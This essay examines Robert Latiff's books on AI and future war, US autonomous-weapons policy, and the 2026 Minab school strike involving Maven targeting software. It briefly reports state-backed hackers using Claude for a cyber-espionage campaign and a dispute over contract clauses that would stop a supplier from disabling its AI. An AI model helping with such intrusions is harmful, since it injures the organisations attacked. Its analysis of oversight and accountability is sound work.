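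Latiff later went beyond these practical objections when Reichberg asked him why the international community should not just ban AI in weapons. He answered that a ban would be "neither feasible nor advisable", because such weapons are useful in combat and could give an advantage to the forces that lead in them. Reichberg's question covered much more than weapons that choose their own targets, so the answer does not flatly contradict what Latiff told Harshaw. It does show that he wants his own side to have the technology, as well as strict rules for it.

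The talks at the United Nations have so far borne out his doubts about a ban. In 2016, governments set up an expert group on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In 2023 the UN called for a binding treaty by 2026. The group was still discussing a draft in 2025, and in July 2026 Just Security reported that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagreed about what an autonomous weapon is. Governments have not reached the arms-control agreement that Latiff prefers either.

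### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Without a treaty, the main limits on American autonomous weapons are those the Pentagon sets itself. Latiff told Harshaw that a 2012 policy had established that "a real human always has to be in the loop", which he welcomed. But no guidance had followed on how to carry it out, and he accused the department of a "head-in-the-sand approach".

The policy contains no such rule. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), the directive in force when Latiff spoke, required designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to a weapon's use of force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, keeps the phrase. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to release a weapon that then picks its own targets, with nobody approving each attack. The directive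 also sets out how officials may approve such weapons. A Defense Department official makes the same mistake as Latiff in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), citing the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

The directive requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before the military fields it. Tests must give enough confidence that the weapon will work against enemies who adapt. If it cannot finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. These rules address much of Latiff's worry about weapons that nobody understands, but officials could still approve a swarm that hunts fighters in a city. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against incoming weapons are exempt from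 the senior review. This exemption seems to include Patriot batteries like the one that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. The directive does not cover cyber weapons.

Latiff is therefore right that the standard lacks guidance, since nobody has defined "appropriate". He is too harsh about the procedure, because officials must follow the review process. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "a flexible term", since the right amount of judgment varies from case to case. That flexibility is reasonable for weapons as different as a torpedo and a drone swarm, but it makes a violation very hard to prove. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for keeping the ambiguity. According to Breaking Defense, the revision added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. It also made the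 under secretary for policy responsible for issuing the guidance that Latiff had found missing.

The silence he complained of continued. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had been reviewed. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are without knowing whether any weapon has been rejected.

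The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and requires it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, and no report of a new version had appeared by early December. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that the update did not greatly worry him, because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he thought Congress could usefully write a requirement for human judgment into law.

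The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to do that. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee's draft defence bill would turn the existing review process into law and require operators to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it. Weapons would have to keep records of how they selected targets, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. This comes close to the firm requirements Latiff wants, and the records would help investigators establish who was responsible for a wrongful death. But the House committee's version is vaguer and defers more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law. The Pentagon had also asked for a two-thirds cut to the budget of its operational testing office, which would oversee much of this work.

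Meanwhile the Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026. It should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate whatever powers are available. They have set 7 January as the date for nominating a commander, but the overdue directive has no new public deadline.

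Latiff puts more faith in contracts than in directives. Contractors do most of the Pentagon's research, and Latiff writes that "if it is not in the contract, words are meaningless". Liang reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. The White House memorandum now directs agencies to use contract clauses to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this rule to the Anthropic dispute. Latiff was right that contracts matter, but he expected the government to use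 them to limit its suppliers, and in this case it used them to remove limits that a supplier wanted.

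## Where critics disagree with Latiff and what has happened since

### How reviewers received the book

Trade reviewers, who write mainly for booksellers and librarians, liked *Future War*, mostly for its attention to questions beyond technology. Kirkus thought Latiff's interest in larger questions raised the book above technical discussions of new weapons. Publishers Weekly called it important because of its focus on ethics. In a starred Booklist review reprinted by Knopf Doubleday, Tony Miksanek called it "cautionary and chilling". Library Journal praised Latiff as a "trained philosopher", though his degrees are in physics and materials science.

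Penguin Random House's page for the book also carries endorsements from James Clapper, a former director of national intelligence, and Vint Cerf, one of the inventors of the internet, among others. Publishers collect such praise to sell books, so it is weak evidence that Latiff is right.

Reviewers with a professional interest in war were more critical. Thompson admired Latiff's grasp of the technologies but wrote that the last two chapters "border on diatribe", because Latiff strings together unrelated anecdotes about the failings of politicians, the media and the military. Mills found him strong on ideals but "weak on policy pragmatism", and said he borrowed many of his proposals from other writers. Mills still expected the book to outlast most others in its genre, because Latiff predicts neither a single decisive weapon nor the end of the world.

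Clark complained that Latiff offered little on how to solve the ethical problems he raised. Clark also disliked the calm tone of experts who write as if war were as natural as the weather, and wanted them to put as much imagination into avoiding war as into planning it. Allen, the most sympathetic of these readers, used the book to argue that governments should make decisions about war more slowly and keep them under human control.

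### Does new technology make war more likely?

Latiff discussed how to avoid war in *Future Peace* (2022), written between 2018 and 2020. The book focuses more on the computer systems that advise commanders than on weapons, and it describes the American military as a "giant armed nervous system" in which one fault could spread into a war. The journal *Existenz* then published essays by four critics and a reply from Latiff. The issue is dated Spring 2022 but came out in February 2024, which is why its contributors discuss the Hamas attack of October 2023.

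Lucas argues that Latiff confuses the causes of war with its character. Wars start because governments fail to reach a political or economic settlement and turn to force, while technology affects how destructive the fighting is and often who wins. Lucas says that no war has happened because somebody had built drones or precision-guided bombs. The United States built small nuclear weapons specifically to use in a European war, but never did so. Precision bombs helped to end the Gulf War of 1991, but that war began for ordinary political reasons when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

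This is a good challenge, but it demands too much. Drones could make war more likely without being the reason for any particular war, just as cheap alcohol can increase the number of fights in a town without being what any of them is about.

Lucas also credits precision weapons with much lower death tolls, but Clark's figures complicate this claim. The 1991 war killed between 8,000 and 26,000 Iraqis in combat, but about 100,000 civilians died as a consequence of it. The coalition lost 292 people. After the 2003 invasion, the civilian toll may have reached 460,000, against 4,809 coalition deaths. Clark points to disease, thirst and hunger, and to the insurgencies and civil wars that tend to follow an intervention. Better bombs do little to prevent these, so a leader who judges a war's likely death toll by the accuracy of its opening strikes will badly underestimate it.

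Latiff replied that he "could not agree more" that wars have political causes. He was not sure he had ever said that technology causes more of them, and if he had, he had "sent the wrong message". But he had come very close to saying so in the preface to *Future Peace*, which Khan quotes at length in *Robert H. Latiff*. There he warns that new technologies "may actually increase the chances of war". Even in the reply, Latiff maintains that conflict becomes more likely as it becomes cheaper.

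Latiff now argues that leaders' unquestioning faith in new weapons helps them decide to fight. This is easier to believe, because leaders act on what they expect to happen, but he admits that it is hard to prove. His main example is Vladimir Putin, who boasted of unstoppable new missiles before invading Ukraine. But Putin had presented most of those missiles in March 2018, almost four years before the invasion, and Latiff says the boast matters only if Putin believed it. Latiff also suggests that Israel's trust in its technology gave it a false sense of safety before October 2023. That is evidence of overconfidence, but Israel was the country attacked, so it does not show that overconfidence helps leaders decide to fight.

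Jenkins (2022), in *Cheap War and What It Will Do*, defends the broader claim by arguing from economics that people want more of something when it gets cheaper. American wars have become more expensive and now cost trillions of dollars, but voters hardly notice because the government borrows the money and volunteers take the physical risk. The argument is persuasive, but it depends mostly on borrowing and the volunteer force and rather little on technology. Lucas would accept much of it, having also blamed the public's indifference on low casualties combined with a volunteer army.

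Jenkins would make supporting a war riskier by holding a national vote before any war and making only those who vote yes liable to be drafted for it. Jenkins acknowledges that people who think a war is just could vote no to avoid the draft. Latiff answered that the scheme was no more workable than an ordinary draft.

In *Accidental Escalation and Future of War and Peace*, Bratton (2022) offers some evidence that the American military does not think war has become easy. In twenty years of teaching officers, Bratton has rarely heard one say that future conflicts would be easy, though politicians may be more optimistic. Bratton thinks the greater danger described in *Future Peace* is a war that nobody chooses, and recommends the work of Scott Sagan, who used declassified documents to show how accidents nearly led to nuclear escalation during the Cold War. Accidents are most dangerous in systems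 whose parts interact in ways the designers did not foresee and react too fast for people to intervene. Lucas's objection does not apply to this danger, and Lucas agrees that automation increases the risk of accidents.

Reichberg finds both deliberate and accidental routes to war plausible but wants evidence for each. Reichberg thinks Latiff should worry less about AI such as the Aegis system, which defends warships against missiles, because it mostly follows rules that experts wrote and the navy has tested it for years. Reichberg also cites the researcher Nathan Leys's suggestion that autonomous weapons could sometimes calm a crisis, because a government can call an attack by a machine a malfunction and nobody grieves when the other side shoots down a drone.

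The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best test so far. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the Trump administration put unprecedented faith in automated systems. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 in the first month. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and the danger kept most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

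This is close to what Latiff feared. In his reply to the critics, he had warned that a war with Iran would have enormous consequences. But Feldstein's remark explains why leaders expected to win quickly, and it is unknown whether they would have held back if they had expected a long war.

### How the forecasts have held up

In 2019 Mills judged that Latiff's predictions had "fared relatively well" after a year and a half. They still look right about the direction of change, though Latiff often expected changes too soon.

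Latiff expected robots to do most of the fighting. Drones now dominate much of the battlefield in Ukraine, but Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the tens of thousands of drones at the front were mostly under remote control and did not really cooperate with one another. He expects large cooperating swarms, but perhaps not for several decades. Even automatic missile defences, which have existed since the 1980s, have seldom operated in fully automatic mode in combat.

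Even so, the pressure towards autonomy that Latiff described is real. Scharre compares it to stock trading, where firms had to automate because their rivals did, and where programs reacting to one another have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but two opposing armies have no equivalent mechanism.

Lasers now have a modest role on the battlefield. Israel announced in May 2025 that its forces had used prototype lasers to shoot down dozens of enemy drones. This is an inexpensive way to stop inexpensive weapons, but it is far short of destroying ballistic missiles. Cyberattacks have matched Latiff's forecast more in their methods than in their effects. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-backed hackers had used its model Claude to do most of the work in a campaign against about thirty organisations. The hackers were spying,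 however, whereas *Future War* opens with malicious software tearing power-station turbines apart.

Latiff's predictions about human enhancement are the furthest from what has happened since. He was right that soldiers would become a source of data. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025) report in *Moving at WARP Speed Toward Developing the Cyborg Soldier* that American special operations forces have begun to use a wearable system with 25 small sensors that track heart rate, stress, fatigue and exposure to hazards. Devices that would respond to those readings by stimulating the brain or injecting a drug are still proposals. Giordano and DiEuliis favour going further, so they have no reason to play down what already exists, but they describe nothing like Latiff's soldier who feels no pain. They raise the same questions as Latiff about consent and whether doctors can undo the changes.

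Mills correctly expected hypersonic missiles, which Latiff does discuss, to matter sooner than modified soldiers. Mills also doubted Latiff's claim that advanced technology was spreading to weaker countries and armed groups, because few states can afford the best fighter aircraft and the gap between those aircraft and everyone else's had grown to whole generations. Mills conceded that the claim was more believable for hobby drones and homemade bombs, which turned out to matter a great deal. Allen had already watched Islamic State fighters in Iraq use shop-bought drones to carry explosives in 2016. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled small drones deep into Russia in lorries and used them to destroy long-range bombers that it could never have matched in the air. Iran has kept tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz without an air force anything like America's.

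Mills was right about the most expensive weapons, but Latiff better understood what a weak side needs. Latiff (2022) puts the point more carefully in *Urges to violence*, an extract from *Future Peace*, writing that the cost of "some weapons" no longer stops anyone from getting them.

### Human judgment and the school at Minab

At about 10:45 on the first morning of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyiba elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 157, according to a United Nations mission, to at least 175 in early press reports. UN and Iranian officials said more than 100 of the dead were children under 12.

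The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall was built between them at some point from 2013 to 2016. The school had its own website. A Reuters investigation, carried in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, concluded that at least one American Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the cluster of buildings. President Trump suggested that Iran might also have Tomahawks, but no American official has offered evidence that it does. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault.

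Precision helps a Tomahawk missile hit the building its operators have chosen, but it doesn't protect a school if they have chosen one as the target.

American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to officials, Maven identified the most important targets and helped choose weapons for them. Because people decide whether to attack, Maven is a decision-support system rather than an autonomous weapon, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. In the exchange on *Future Peace*, Reichberg had warned that arms-control talks were neglecting this kind of software, even though people under severe time pressure may rely on it too heavily.

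Accounts of what went wrong differ mainly in how much they blame the software:

- Sources told Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had relied on out-of-date information. A reviewer who saw only the old records would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
- Three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relates.
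- An unreleased Pentagon review reportedly blames old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions all three in its summary but only the AI in its headline.
- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) sets this beside the view of David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, that a person made the final decision.

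These accounts can all be true. Suppose an old database listed the whole compound as a naval base. Maven could have passed the site on as a target, and an officer looking at the same old data could have approved it. Having a person in the loop would then have added no new information. The type of AI would hardly matter in that case, because even a simple, well-tested program would have repeated the mistake. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude worked with Maven to pick out points of interest and did not create targets directly, which leaves open whether Claude had any part in this one.

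Speed explains less about the Minab strike than it seems to. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, which is too little time to investigate a building, but fixed sites can be checked before a war begins. The school was a fixed site, and the wall had stood for about ten years. Spending an hour on each of a thousand such sites would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift. If the site was on a list drawn up in advance, the planners had months to check it, whereas the crew of the Patriot battery that shot down a British jet in 2003 had only seconds. In that case, the loss of judgment was a choice about staff and priorities, which fits Latiff's complaint about leaders who are dazzled by technology better than his complaint about speed.

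The strike also exposes a gap in Latiff's moral test, which is whether the person who kills has the right intention. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told *60 Minutes* that "we never target civilians", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. This may well be true of Minab, where the planners probably meant to hit a naval base. But the law of armed conflict also requires commanders to take reasonable care to verify a target, and someone with good intentions can still fail to do that. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

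The public still does not know several facts that would settle the argument: whether Maven put the school on a list or only displayed a list that people had made, what the approving officer saw, and how long that officer had to decide. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the site of the school had been hit, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late October.

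Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More automation is a sensible remedy, though Latiff might dislike it. A program that compares old and new satellite images, or searches for a school's website, could have caught this error with little effort. Such a program will save lives only if the officer who receives its warning has the time and authority to stop the strike.
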